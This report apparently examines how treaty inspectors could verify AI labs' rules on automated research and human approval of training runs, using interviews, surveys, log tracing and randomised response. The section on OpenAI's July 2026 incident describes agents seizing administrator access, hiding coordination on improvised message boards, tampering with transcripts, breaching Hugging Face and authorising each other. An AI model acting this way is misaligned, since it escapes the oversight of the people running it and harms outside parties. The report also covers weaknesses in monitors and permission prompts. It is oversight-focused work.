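METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, the METR team interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed staff surveys, figures on staffing and computing power, and performance data for released and unreleased models. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. This is a share of the extra speed, so it does not mean that AI did 80% of the research.

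Even with that access, METR's estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how it analysed the benchmarks, and including models from other labs lowered the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't redo the analysis. METR adds in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

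In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A treaty that forbade AI from more than doubling the pace of research would face the same difficulty, because a range of 1.1 to 2.9 includes values both below and above that limit.

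### Asking about a named day and a named task

An inspector can avoid much of this by asking employees about things they did. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic quotes one employee who says it has been about five months "since I last wrote any code myself", and another who says that models implement, test and evaluate ideas an order of magnitude faster than before. The first comment is about what the speaker did, so an inspector could test it by looking for code that the speaker typed during those months. The second compares the present with a past that the speaker may not remember well, and no single record could confirm it.

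"What percentage of your work is automated?" is a poor question for inspectors to ask. The employee has to decide whether to count hours, code or decisions, and then estimate an average over weeks that she did not keep track of. She may also forget the work that agents have taken over completely, because she no longer thinks of it as her work.

The questions on the right of this table ask for less, but each has an answer that the employee could know firsthand.

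| Question that fails | What goes wrong | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| What percentage of your work is automated? | The employee has to invent a unit | Which pieces of work did you give to an agent last Tuesday? |
| Does AI write most of your code? | "Write" could mean drafting, editing or finishing | Who wrote the first draft of this script, and what did you change? |
| How much faster are you with agents? | She has to imagine the day without them | When did you ask for this result, when did it arrive, and what did you do in between? |
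| Do you supervise your agents closely? | Few people would say no | How many times did you stop or redirect the agent on this task? |
| Do agents lead your projects? | "Lead" could mean proposing or deciding | Who chose the experiment that came after this one? |

At the invented lab, a researcher tells the inspector that agents do "about 80%" of her work. The inspector asks about last Tuesday. She remembers wanting to know why a model had got worse at long algebra problems. An agent drafted a plan, and she struck out one experiment and added another. The agent wrote all the code and started fourteen runs, and she stopped one that looked broken. The agent drafted the page of results, but she rewrote the conclusion because she thought it claimed too much.

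In this account, the employee chose the question, and the agent wrote the first draft of the plan, the code and the results. She stepped in three times, to change the plan, stop a run and rewrite the conclusion. The account gives no percentage, but inspectors could ask fifty employees the same questions and report, for example, that an agent drafted the plan in 41 cases and that nobody changed it in 12 of those. They could repeat this a year later and compare the counts, provided they chose the people and the days in the same way.

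The question "Who wrote the first draft?" works best when the inspector asks it separately for the plan, the code and the analysis. An agent may write all the code for an experiment that a person designed in detail, or it may design an experiment that a person then codes by hand, although the second case is probably rare now. A single question about "the work" would not separate these cases, and the difference matters a great deal if the treaty restricts autonomous research rather than automated coding.

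How often a person stepped in is harder to interpret. OpenAI used an AI system to classify its researchers' agent sessions and found that, over the previous six months, someone intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This covers only tasks whose outcome OpenAI could establish. Anthropic also uses an AI judge, but counts a session as successful only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections. By that standard, Claude succeeded on 76% of the most open-ended tasks in May 2026. A session in which a person corrected the agent halfway through could therefore count as a success at OpenAI but not at Anthropic.

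An employee may never have stepped in because her agent did excellent work or because she wasn't watching it. Wilmers and colleagues found that even non-technical employees at Anthropic would need half of their working week to read everything their agents produced. So when a researcher says that she left an agent alone for six hours, the inspector should ask what she looked at in that time and what would have made her stop the agent. If she was asleep, the lack of interventions is not evidence of the agent's competence.

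The inspector should pick the day the employee describes. An employee who picks her own will probably choose a memorable one, and a lab that wants to look compliant could suggest a day full of meetings and careful reviews. A recent day is easier to remember, and a calendar or a list of the day's tasks can help her remember without supplying the answer. Any one day may be unusual, particularly just before a model release, so inspectors need accounts of many days across teams to understand the whole lab. Comparing these accounts with the lab's logs is a separate job, done after the interview.

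### A regular survey and a time tracker

Inspectors' task would be easier if the lab had been collecting such information all along. In proposals from the research organisation GovAI, Chan and colleagues suggest two ways to do this that directly concern how much of the work agents do.

One method is a regular staff survey. For each kind of task, such as coding, designing experiments, analysing data or reviewing AI output, researchers would say by what percentage AI speeds up their work and how many hours a week it saves them. They would also say how far AI could replace a newly hired junior researcher, how their daily tasks had changed over a set number of months, and how much they expect AI tools to speed up progress over the next six months. The survey would cost little, since most companies already have the means to run one, though employees may tire of answering. The results could also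 show whether agents help safety teams less than the teams that build more capable models.

Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the answers would be subjective and might not match objective measures of output. People may overrate a tool while it is new, then underrate it once they are used to it and expect more. They may also leave out tasks that AI has taken over entirely, and the survey would not capture new work that automation creates, such as reading agents' logs.

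These limits seriously affect the questions about speed and hours saved, which require the same imagined comparison that misled the developers in METR's trial. Even if every answer were too high, repeating the survey could still reveal the trend, but only if the error stayed about the same size. If researchers come to take their agents for granted, reported gains could level off while the agents do more of the work. The question about how daily tasks have shifted is more useful to an inspector because it is about the employee's own experience, and it would be better still if it named the two weeks to compare.

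The other proposal is to measure researchers' time automatically. Software on a researcher's computer would use AI to sort what is on her screen into categories. Some categories cover the research itself, such as writing code, designing experiments, reading papers and attending meetings. Others cover working with AI, such as instructing an agent, reviewing its output or finding out why it went wrong. The lab would report the mean and median share of time spent in each category and track these over several months. Chan and colleagues would regard a large shift from the research itself to working with AI as strong evidence of automation.

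A time tracker does not depend on memory, but it misses the time a researcher spends thinking about a problem on her walk home. It also can't measure whether an hour of reviewing agents' work took more effort than an hour of coding. Time may move between categories because the company changed its priorities, and researchers who have different skills or work on different problems are hard to compare. Employees may also object to the surveillance. Chan and colleagues rate the proposal as moderately feasible and expect it to become easier as AI takes over sorting time into categories.

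The tracker measures a person's own time, so it would miss most of what their agents do. Suppose the researcher at the invented lab spends half an hour of her eight-hour day giving instructions to agents and reading their summaries, and the rest in meetings and reading papers. The tracker would show her spending about 6% of her time on AI. If her agents ran for 24.8 hours, they would still account for 76% of the total time that she and they worked. An inspector who had both figures could ask her about that day, starting with what she read in the half hour and what the agents did that she never looked at.

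## Tracing who approved a run that an agent started

The invented lab's other rule is that a named human must approve every training run above a set size before it starts. To check whether the lab obeys this rule, an inspector has to take a single run and find the person who decided it could go ahead, because counts of hours or first drafts would not settle the question. Several people may have approved something along the way, and each may sincerely believe that someone else approved the run.

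### The chain behind a run

The researcher can leave agents working on algebra problems overnight only because someone gave her team computing time, say 5,000 chips for three months. Whoever granted it approved a budget, and probably a research aim, without seeing most of the runs that would use it. The largest runs may be an exception. Chan and colleagues note that pre-training, the long first stage of building a model, takes months of planning and dedicated hardware, so the person who reserved the chips may have known exactly which run they were for. The person who granted the computing time and the team's manager could tell inspectors what it was meant for.

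The agent also needs an account. When the researcher lets it use hers, she accepts that it will act in her name, but she has not approved any particular act. She would know which agents had her credentials, and the staff who issue accounts would know whether several users shared one. Until early July 2026, many research jobs at OpenAI shared a credential for Artifactory, an internal store of software packages. OpenAI adds in its technical report on the Hugging Face break-in that responders later removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created. An account name in a log may therefore refer to many users or to no human.

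The agent software's settings determine what the agent may do without asking. They might let it submit any job, or only jobs below a certain size. Approval given through the settings is standing approval, which isn't specific to any one run. The engineers who maintain the software know the default settings, and the researcher knows whether she changed them, but none of them necessarily knows about a particular run.

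Once the agent submits the job, the cluster engineer on duty can see it in the queue. If he notices a large run and lets it through, he may have checked only that enough chips were free, assuming someone else had checked the approval. He can tell an inspector what he looked at. If he never opened the queue, the job passed through it without anyone approving it at that stage.

Someone who can stop a run and leaves it going has arguably approved it, but only if she knew about it. An inspector therefore needs to know who had that power and what each of them knew about the run. Records may not even show who stopped a run. For example, a large share of the OpenAI agents involved in the break-in stopped at the same time early on 12 July 2026. METR thinks some external process probably ended them, but does not know why. Staff who manage the cluster might be able to explain what happened.

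### Four kinds of approval

A scheduler only has to determine whether a job may start, so a single field reading "approved" is enough to keep the cluster working. At the invented lab, four different kinds of event could enter "approved" in the log.

| Kind of approval | What happened | How "approved" got into the log | Does it meet the rule? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of each run | A manager considered the request for this run and accepted it before the start | She pressed the button | Yes |
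| Standing approval | On Monday, she told the agents to train whatever they needed that week | The software copies her name into each request | No, because she made no decision about this run |
| Approval by default | The request waited for two hours and nobody objected | A timer changed the status | No, because no person decided |
| Approval after the fact | She accepted the run on Wednesday, when it had already finished | She filled in the missing entry | No, because the decision came after the start |

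A reliable timestamp would show that a run was approved after it started, as long as the form does not let people enter an earlier date. Standing approval and approval by default are harder to detect because both can leave a record with a real manager's name and an approval time before the run started. The people who built the approval software can explain what changes a run's status to approved, and the manager can say whether she did anything to approve that run.

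The rule's wording leaves some cases open. If a manager approves a plan that lists six large runs, with the size and purpose of each, she has decided on every run, so a single approval probably meets the rule. If the plan says "up to six large runs as needed", she has given standing approval. A run that crashes and resumes from a saved copy may get a new job number and start time, though few managers would expect to approve it again. An agent might also extend a run that began below the set size until it is well above it, so there was nothing to approve at the start. The parties would do better to settle these cases in the agreement than to leave inspectors to argue about them with staff.

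### Written permissions and actual decisions

Two of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose would give an inspector somewhere to start. One is a permission list, in which the lab would record the level of human review, if any, that an agent needs for each important action, such as changing production code, starting a training run or opening sensitive data. The lab would also record notable exceptions. The invented lab's list might allow agents to start small runs freely, but for large ones only to prepare a request for a manager.

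Such a list should be fairly easy to produce, because any lab that uses agents already has to make these choices. However, it describes policy, and practice may differ. Chan and colleagues warn that a lab may grant exceptions easily or that human approval may be perfunctory. An inspector could check for this by reading one entry to a researcher and asking when she last saw someone depart from it. The right level of detail is also hard to choose. An entry such as "agents may run experiments" is too vague to check, while a very detailed list could expose weaknesses in the lab's security and would be hard to compare with another lab's.

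The other measure, the survey on high-stakes decisions, concerns practice. Its questions include whether an AI system supplied analysis that informed a decision or flagged a risk that changed it. The survey could cover how a lab divides computing power among teams as well as the launch of runs, so it could cover the start of the approval chain.

The answers could reveal a weakness in the invented lab's rule. Suppose an agent designs a large run, writes the request, analyses the likely cost and recommends approval. The manager reads all of this carefully and approves the run. The lab has complied, because a named human approved the run before it started, but everything she knew about it came from the agent that requested it. If the parties object to that, they need a stricter rule, perhaps one requiring a second person to check the request independently.

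Chan and colleagues rate the survey as less feasible than the list because a lab must first decide which decisions count as high-stakes. They also consider the answers highly sensitive, since they would reveal the company's strategy and how it makes decisions. Among other things, they suggest that governments collect such data confidentially, possibly as totals for the whole industry. Totals could show a trend, but to trace one run, an inspector would need the approver's answers about that run.

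### How often people let agents act without asking

Most of the published data on this come from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which can ask its user for permission before it runs a command. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people who had used it for fewer than 50 sessions let it work with no manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and those who had used it for around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. By default, it asked about every action at the time, so these users had chosen to turn the questions off.

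Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns against 5% for new users. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it stops.) Anthropic thinks this shows that these users had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in when necessary, and argues that good oversight does not require approving every action. That may well be right for writing code, where a person can usually undo a mistake. But watching and stepping in is approval by default, since the agent goes ahead unless someone objects, and the invented lab's rule does not allow that for large runs.

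Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Many of those prompts are for harmless commands, so the high rate doesn't by itself show that users are careless. But the same users reject 39% of the agent's plans, which suggests that they examine a plan more carefully than a single command. A manager might likewise give more thought to a research plan that clearly marks one large run than to the fortieth request of the day. A quarter of interactive sessions begin in a mode that skips permission prompts.

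Anthropic also tested how well people spot a bad request. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work on coding tasks and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers were working in a practice environment on code that was not theirs, so they had less to lose than a lab employee working on a real cluster. Even so, the decline is a reason to ask an approver how many requests she had already handled that day.

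An automated check called auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. It uses a separate AI classifier to review each action and lets the agent continue if the classifier finds nothing wrong. Anthropic made auto mode the default for several groups of customers in August 2026, and it is also the default for Claude Code inside the company. It once stopped an agent there from deleting jobs that were training models on hundreds of chips. The programmer Simon Willison agrees that auto mode is better than asking people to confirm every few steps, but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

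When the classifier passes an action, the human approval behind it is someone's earlier decision to let the agent do whatever the classifier allows. The classifier checks for actions that are destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. A very large training run on the lab's own chips might be none of these, so the classifier could pass a run that breaches the agreement. Anthropic lets organisations add rules that block chosen actions outright, which a lab could use to guard against this.

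These figures apply only partly to AI labs, because they mostly describe outside customers using one company's product. A permission prompt also usually concerns a single command, and a lab is likely to take more care over a run that needs thousands of chips. There is less evidence from inside labs. Between August and December 2025, the average number of times Anthropic staff stepped in during a Claude Code session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Staff were evidently giving the agent more autonomy, but the figures don't cover who approved large runs or how. The trend is still a good reason for an inspector to ask managers how many approval requests they have received and when they last refused one.

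### The restart of 7 July 2026

Inspectors would want to trace decisions like the one OpenAI's staff made in July 2026 to restart paused experiments. In late June, agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory while taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must use a specific flaw in a program to retrieve hidden data. On 4 July, the volume of agent activity knocked Artifactory offline. OpenAI paused a number of evaluations, rebuilt Artifactory and blocked the route the agents had used to gain control. METR reports that on 7 July OpenAI approved restarting the experiments. Researchers then launched several large ones with tens of thousands of agents, many of which ran for days. Some of these agents later broke into Hugging Face.

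METR attributes the approval to OpenAI without naming a person. The experiments tested existing models, so the invented lab's rule on training runs would not have covered them. The case is still a useful example because a human decision allowed a whole class of experiments to resume, people launched them, and agents then took steps that nobody had approved. If no one reviewed each experiment separately, the decision to resume was a standing approval for the whole class.

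By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen several warnings. According to OpenAI, an internal team had noticed in late May that an agent was using an improvised message board and getting onto the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security alert led responders to an ExploitGym test whose agents were using Artifactory as a message board and as a way into other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, responders found the administrator-level break-in. But the leaders of incident detection and response did not yet recognise that the message board existed or why it mattered.

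The approver could therefore have known about the outage and the repairs without knowing that agents had been helping one another get around restrictions. An honest approver might tell an inspector that she restarted the tests because the security team had fixed Artifactory. The inspector would then need to ask the May team and the June on-call staff whom they had told.

The approver could also have asked whether the agents would be monitored, whether their tasks were possible, and how long they would be allowed to keep trying. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the company's monitors, which read agents' written reasoning for signs of trouble, were not running on these tests. METR notes that ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its target programs cannot be exploited in the intended way, and that agents with impossible tasks tend to look for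 ways to cheat.

She could hardly have predicted what the agents would do next. About three hours after the earliest agents in METR's dataset began work, OpenAI's agents had reached the public internet again. They then exploited previously unknown flaws in Artifactory and built a new message board by writing messages as folder names. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board, about 700 joined the attack, and some tampered with their own transcripts. But limiting the damage didn't require predicting these steps. OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

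The agents also accepted approval from one another. One hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems because its task did not cover them. Another then posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent took this as authorisation and continued. One of the AI agents that METR used for its analysis even suggested that a deceptive change to Hugging Face's code was less concerning because other agents on the board had approved it. An inspector who finds the word "approved" in a transcript should ask whether a person gave the approval.

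On 27 June, the test kept running after responders had traced the suspicious activity to it. OpenAI has since promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it. For the most severe alerts, responders are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Under the new practice, an inspector could ask who received a given page, when, and what convinced them to let the work continue.

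### One run, traced back

At the invented lab, an agent files a request for a training run well above the set size at 21:05 on a Tuesday. The log shows the status changing to "approved" at 23:05, with a manager's name beside it, and the run starting at 01:50. The inspector interviews the cluster engineer, the researcher whose account the agent used, the engineer who maintains the approval software, and the manager. Both sets of answers below are consistent with the log.

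| Question | First set of answers | Second set of answers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. To the cluster engineer: what issued the start command, and from whose account? | An agent, from the researcher's account | An agent, from the researcher's account |
| 2. To the researcher: what had you told the agent it could do without asking you? | Start small runs only | Whatever it needed to settle the question |
| 3. To the researcher: when did you learn that there would be a large run? | On Tuesday afternoon, when she read the plan | At breakfast on Wednesday |
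| 4. To the software engineer: what can change the status to "approved"? | Only the reviewer's own click | A click, or two hours without an objection |
| 5. To the manager: how did you hear about the request? | She saw a message on Tuesday evening | She doesn't remember hearing about it |
| 6. To the manager: what did you do about it, and when? | She read it and approved it at about eleven | Nothing, because she had gone to bed at ten |
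| 7. To the software engineer: what would have happened if she had not answered? | The run would have waited | The run would have started anyway |
| 8. To the cluster engineer: did the run change between approval and start? | No | No |
| 9. To the cluster engineer: could you have stopped it, and did you consider doing so? | Yes, but he saw the approval and had no reason to | Yes, but he saw the approval and had no reason to |

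If the first set is true, the lab complied with the rule because a named manager made a decision about this run before it started. The agent's part in preparing the request and issuing the command doesn't affect compliance.

If the second set is true, nobody decided to approve this run. The manager's name appears because she was the assigned reviewer, and the gap of exactly two hours came from the timer. The lab has broken the rule, although the cluster engineer acted reasonably on what he saw and the researcher may have assumed that the system would stop anything that needed approval. The closest anyone came to approving the run was deciding to introduce the timer, perhaps months earlier. The inspector should find out who made that decision, whether that person knew the timer would apply to large runs, and how many other runs have started the same way.

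The answer to question 8 could also change the result. Suppose the manager did read and approve the request at 23:05, but the agent doubled the number of chips at 01:30. She would truthfully say she had approved the run, and the log would show her approval, but the run that started used twice as many chips as the one she approved.

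## Finding working practices that leave no record

The inspector could trace that run because the log listed a name and times to ask about. Other practices at the invented lab may leave no entry, or one that looks normal, so an inspector who works only from the log has no reason to ask about them.

Most of what goes unrecorded is human conduct. As Chan and colleagues point out, a company can monitor its agents continuously, but few employees would accept the same monitoring. If a manager tells a researcher in the corridor to go ahead with a large run, the lab may have a record of every command the agent then issues but not of the conversation.

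### Six practices and the evidence for them

| Practice | Example at the invented lab | Why the records miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Spoken approval | A manager says "go ahead" in a corridor | Nobody writes the conversation down |
| Borrowed account | A researcher's agents use a colleague's account because it has a larger budget | The log names the colleague |
| Outside tools | A team runs an agent on rented machines | The lab's logs cover only its own systems |
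| Unread approval | A manager approves a request without opening it | The entry looks the same as a careful approval |
| Misleading label | A run called "data check" trains a new model | The scheduler stores whatever name the user or agent typed |
| Unenforced rule | A whole team knows that nobody checks requests at weekends | The written policy still contains the rule |

AI companies have published some evidence on three of these. Many of OpenAI's research jobs shared a credential until July 2026, although the company did not say that researchers lent one another accounts. Its figures on agent use also have gaps, but nothing suggests anyone was hiding work.

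The best evidence that people approve requests without reading them is Anthropic's test, in which most of the paid testers let a dangerous command through. The testers were not lab managers, but managers may be under similar pressure. In August 2026, experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI were at their highest since the company began counting in January 2025. OpenAI also had many more chips by then, so agents are not the only explanation. Whatever the cause, a manager whose team starts more runs has more requests to read in the same working day.

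Spoken approvals, misleading labels and unenforced rules are easy to imagine in any busy workplace, but their presence in AI labs is conjecture. Inspectors should ask about them without assuming that they will find them. Employers in other industries often worry about unapproved AI tools, but that worry is a poor guide to a leading lab, where researchers probably have better tools than they could buy. They might still use outside tools to avoid a queue or a spending limit.

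Other workplaces offer better evidence that staff can know about serious wrongdoing long before outsiders do. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines cases from 15 industries between 1978 and 2020. In 80% of them, the wrongdoing was ongoing rather than a single event. Where the end date was known, it typically lasted about three years. At least 90% of the whistleblowers knew the general scope and nature of the wrongdoing. However, the sample consists of well-known cases that somebody exposed, and fraud and safety violations were the most common kinds. It can't show how often people take small shortcuts, or how often those shortcuts lead to something worse.

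### Traces of a habit nobody reported

Some informal practices show up indirectly, because people stop doing something else. For example, attendance at OpenAI's troubleshooting sessions fell as researchers turned to agents for help. Daily posts also fell in one of the main internal channels where researchers ask other teams for technical help. OpenAI checked whether the questions had moved to another channel staffed by people and, as far as it knows, they had not. Over the same year, agents produced much more text that OpenAI classed as technical help.

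Researchers got into the habit of asking an agent before a colleague without any manager having to tell them to. The company could see the change because fewer people were using a room and fewer messages were appearing in a channel. Either sign alone would be ambiguous, since researchers might have had fewer problems or started sending private messages. But agents were also doing more troubleshooting, which makes the new habit a more convincing explanation.

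An inspector could look for similar changes at the invented lab. Suppose the number of large runs doubles while questions to the approvals team fall by half. The form may have become clearer, or researchers may have found a way around it. The inspector can't tell which from the numbers alone, but could use them as a reason to ask researchers, "When did you last contact the approvals team, and what did you do the last time you could have contacted them but didn't?"

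### Asking for the last occasion and the unwritten lesson

A general question about approvals tends to produce the official policy. If the inspector asks how large runs get approved, a researcher may describe the form because the question seems to be about the form. She may not think of a corridor conversation as an approval. The inspector can instead ask, "How did you know that you could start your last large run?" That question is about what the researcher relied on, which may have been a form, a nod or a colleague's assurance that it would be fine.

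Asking about the last occasion, like asking about a named day, stops the staff member from choosing a tidy example. If that occasion was unusually orderly, the inspector can ask about the one before it.

Inspectors can also ask an employee what a new colleague would have to learn that nobody has written down. She can then show what she knows without being asked to admit anything. She might say that the form times out after ten minutes, that one reviewer answers faster than the others, or that restarts don't need a form. Only the last is relevant to the agreement, and she may not realise it.

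Her answer describes a custom she may have learned of secondhand, so the inspector needs to ask when she last followed it herself and who taught it to her. Stitt-Gohdes, Lambrecht and Redmann describe a similar follow-up in a study of office computer users in *The Critical-Incident Technique In Job Behavior Research*. Interviewers asked people for an example of something they did well, then how they had learned to do it.

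### The critical incident technique

That study used a method that the psychologist John Flanagan developed during the Second World War, when the US Army Air Forces wanted to know what made flight training, bombing missions and combat leadership succeed or fail. Existing descriptions of the work were vague, so Flanagan asked combat veterans to report incidents that had significantly helped or harmed their mission. He asked pilots, for example, to recall a time in combat when they had become disoriented or had strong vertigo, and to describe what they "saw, heard, or felt" that brought it on. From these accounts he listed what mattered most for each task. The lists proved more useful than the earlier descriptions for selecting and training airmen.

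Flanagan (1954), in *The critical incident technique*, later set out the method formally. Woolsey (1986), in *The Critical Incident Technique*, gives its two principles: factual reports of behaviour are better than ratings or general impressions, and the study should include only behaviour that made a significant difference to the activity. An incident need not be an emergency to count as critical. *Ambulance professionals’ adaptations in prehospital services*, which used the technique, counted any event that prompted an action with a significant effect on the result.

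A study has five steps, which an inspector could apply to the approval rule as follows:

1. State the aim of the activity in plain words. Here it is that a named person decides on each large run before it starts.
2. Decide who can report and on what. Anyone who requested, approved or watched over a large run in the past two months would qualify.
3. Collect the incidents, usually in interviews.
4. Sort them into kinds.
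5. Report the kinds, with the detail that makes each one clear.

For the third step, Stitt-Gohdes and colleagues say an account should cover what led up to the event, exactly what the employee did and why it worked or failed, what resulted, and whether the result was under the employee's control. The last point is useful at a lab with many agents, where the software's settings may have caused a run to start without approval even though the researcher did everything properly.

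Suppose the inspector asks a researcher about the last time she had trouble getting a large run approved. She says her run was ready at six on a Friday, but the form would have taken until Monday. Her manager, who was leaving, told her to go ahead. The scheduler would not accept a new large run without a form, so she had her agent submit it as a restart of an earlier run, which doesn't require one. The run finished on Sunday. She had learned this workaround from a colleague in her first week.

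From a single account, the inspector has learned of a spoken approval, a misleading label and a gap in the rules that at least one other person uses. The log would show only a restart over a weekend. The inspector might never have thought to ask whether staff disguise new runs as restarts, and the researcher, if asked, might have denied "mislabelling" anything.

Woolsey found that the fourth step was the hardest and that sorting incidents is unavoidably subjective. She had three assistants independently extract incidents from the same interview, and corrected them until all three consistently extracted the same ones. American and Chinese inspectors could similarly sort the accounts separately and then compare results. If one called the lift conversation an approval and the other an evasion, they would at least discover the disagreement before publishing a finding.

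The number of incidents matters more than the number of people. Flanagan thought a study might need anywhere from 100 to 4,000 incidents, depending on how complex the activity was. The rule of thumb is to stop when another 100 incidents add only two or three new kinds of behaviour. In her study of friendship, Woolsey planned to interview 40 women and 40 men but stopped at 35 of each because the accounts were becoming repetitive. At the invented lab, 60 people describing two incidents each would be enough for a first look.

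This is a good way to learn what kinds of practice exist, but it helps little when people keep quiet. Flanagan's veterans were helping their own side train pilots, whereas lab staff would be describing possible breaches to an inspector from a rival state. Woolsey, following Flanagan, treats full and precise detail as a sign that an account is accurate. That standard is too generous when a witness has a reason to lie. Detail is useful to an inspector because somebody can check it.

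### Protecting the person who answers

Critical incidents also can't show how common a practice is. If twelve people describe approving runs without reading the requests, they could be the only twelve who do it or the only twelve willing to talk. Others would understandably be cautious about talking. In the cases that Beri and Baker studied, 57% to 67% of the whistleblowers suffered retaliation, and 20% to 33% had been complicit in the wrongdoing.

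Randomised response is a way to estimate how many people have done something without finding out who they are. Warner proposed it in *Randomized Response* in 1965. At the invented lab, it could work with a spinner that lands on one of two statements. Statement A is "I have approved an agent's run without reading the request", and statement B is "I have not". The spinner lands on A with probability p and on B the rest of the time. The employee spins it where the inspector can't see and, without saying which statement came up, answers "yes" if it is true of her and "no" if it is false.

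A "yes" could therefore come from someone who has approved runs unread and landed on A, or from someone who always reads them and landed on B. The inspector can't tell which, but knows how often the spinner lands on each statement and can work backwards from the whole group's answers:

share = (yes rate + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

Suppose 200 staff who approve agents' runs take part, p is 0.7, and 92 of them (46%) say yes. The top of the fraction is 0.46 + 0.7 − 1, or 0.16, and the bottom is 0.4, so the estimated share is 40%. As a check, if 80 of the 200 have approved a run without reading it, about 56 of them would land on A and say yes. About 36 of the other 120 would land on B and say yes, for a total of 92.

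The spinner adds so much noise that the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 23% to 57%. If all 200 had answered a direct question truthfully, the margin would be about 7 points. The inspector would need about 1,300 people to get that precision with the spinner.

The value of p sets the balance between the employee's privacy and what the inspector can learn. At p = 1, the employee answers the question directly. At p = 0.5, her answer reveals nothing about her, and the inspector learns nothing about the group. At p = 0.7, she has partial protection. If the true share is 40%, someone who says yes has about a 61% chance of having approved a run unread, compared with about 22% for someone who says no. A "yes" is far from proof, but a suspicious employer could still hold it against her, so the lab should not see individual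 answers.

A less precise method can still be better if people lie when asked directly. Suppose only half of the 80 would admit it. A direct question would then put the share at about 20%, and the small margin of error would make that wrong figure look reliable. In this example, if everyone follows the spinner's instructions, randomised response has the smaller typical error unless about four in five or more of the 80 would admit it when asked directly.

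### Do people follow the instructions?

Warner's arithmetic is sound, but he left open whether people would trust the device and use it properly. The evidence since then is mixed.

The most encouraging test used a secret ballot. In 2011, almost 58% of voters in Mississippi rejected an amendment to the state constitution declaring that life begins at fertilisation, although a poll the day before had found only 44% opposed. For *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro later telephoned people who had voted and compared their answers with the official results in 19 counties. Direct questions underestimated the "no" vote by more than 20 points in most of them. Randomised response was among the least biased of the methods they tried, and fewer people refused to answer with it than when asked directly.

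They used a version in which the random device tells some people to give a preset answer. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, tested a similar version online and found it no better than a direct question. About 6,500 people took their survey, in which they could win $2 by predicting the roll of a die. Participants made their predictions privately, so they could cheat without fear of being caught. Since an honest player wins one time in six, the researchers could calculate from the number of claimed wins that about a quarter had cheated. Only about 10% of the cheats admitted it when asked directly.

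Only the crosswise model did better with cheats. It replaces the spinner with a harmless second question, such as whether the respondent's mother was born in January or February. The respondent says only whether her answers to the two questions are the same or different. The calculation is the same as Warner's, with p as the known chance of a "yes" to the harmless question. This method caught almost 30% of the cheats, but it also classed about 11% of the honest players as cheats.

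With those error rates, an inspector could not tell a lab where nobody had approved a run without reading it from a lab where a quarter of the approvers had. The first would appear to have a rate of about 11% and the second just over 15%, but with 200 staff the margin would be 17 points.

Höglinger and Diekmann (2017), in *Uncovering a Blind Spot in Sensitive Question Research*, found the same problem without needing to know who was lying. They asked 1,685 members of a German online panel about things that almost none of them could have experienced. Using the crosswise model, they estimated that 8% had received a donated organ and 5% had had Chagas disease, a tropical infection. Among those asked directly, nobody reported a transplant and two people reported the disease. They also warn that comparing totals, as the Mississippi study did, can miss such errors because false admissions and false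 denials may cancel out.

Confusion probably explains part of this. *Nothing but the truth?* suggests that some people don't understand the instructions and pick an answer at random. A random answer is "yes" half the time, which pulls the estimate towards 50%. If the true share is zero and 10% of staff answer at random, the estimate becomes 5%. If the true share is 40%, the same confusion raises the estimate only to 41%. The method is therefore least reliable for rare practices, which may include the most serious ones.

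Researchers disagree about how much of the crosswise model's apparent success comes from such errors. *More than random responding* (Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch, 2022) defends the model against the charge that random answers account for its higher estimates. The same team earlier tested whether detailed instructions and comprehension checks reduce false positives. An inspector could use both, and Rosenfeld and colleagues think a practice round is important too. Lab staff are presumably more comfortable with probability than most survey respondents, but they may also be quicker to work out what a "yes" suggests about them.

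As another safeguard, the inspector could include a question with a known answer, such as one about organ transplants, and see whether the estimate comes out near zero. With only 200 people this is a weak check, since the margin at zero is still about 16 points, easily enough to hide an 8% error. It would work better if inspectors pooled answers from several labs.

The formula offers some protection against crude cheating. If a lab told all 200 staff to say "no" whatever the spinner showed, the estimated share would be minus 75%, which is impossible. At p = 0.7, any yes rate below 30% gives a negative estimate. But a lab that understood the method could tell staff to answer as though they had always read the requests. About 30% would then say yes, and the estimate would be about zero, which would not look unusual.

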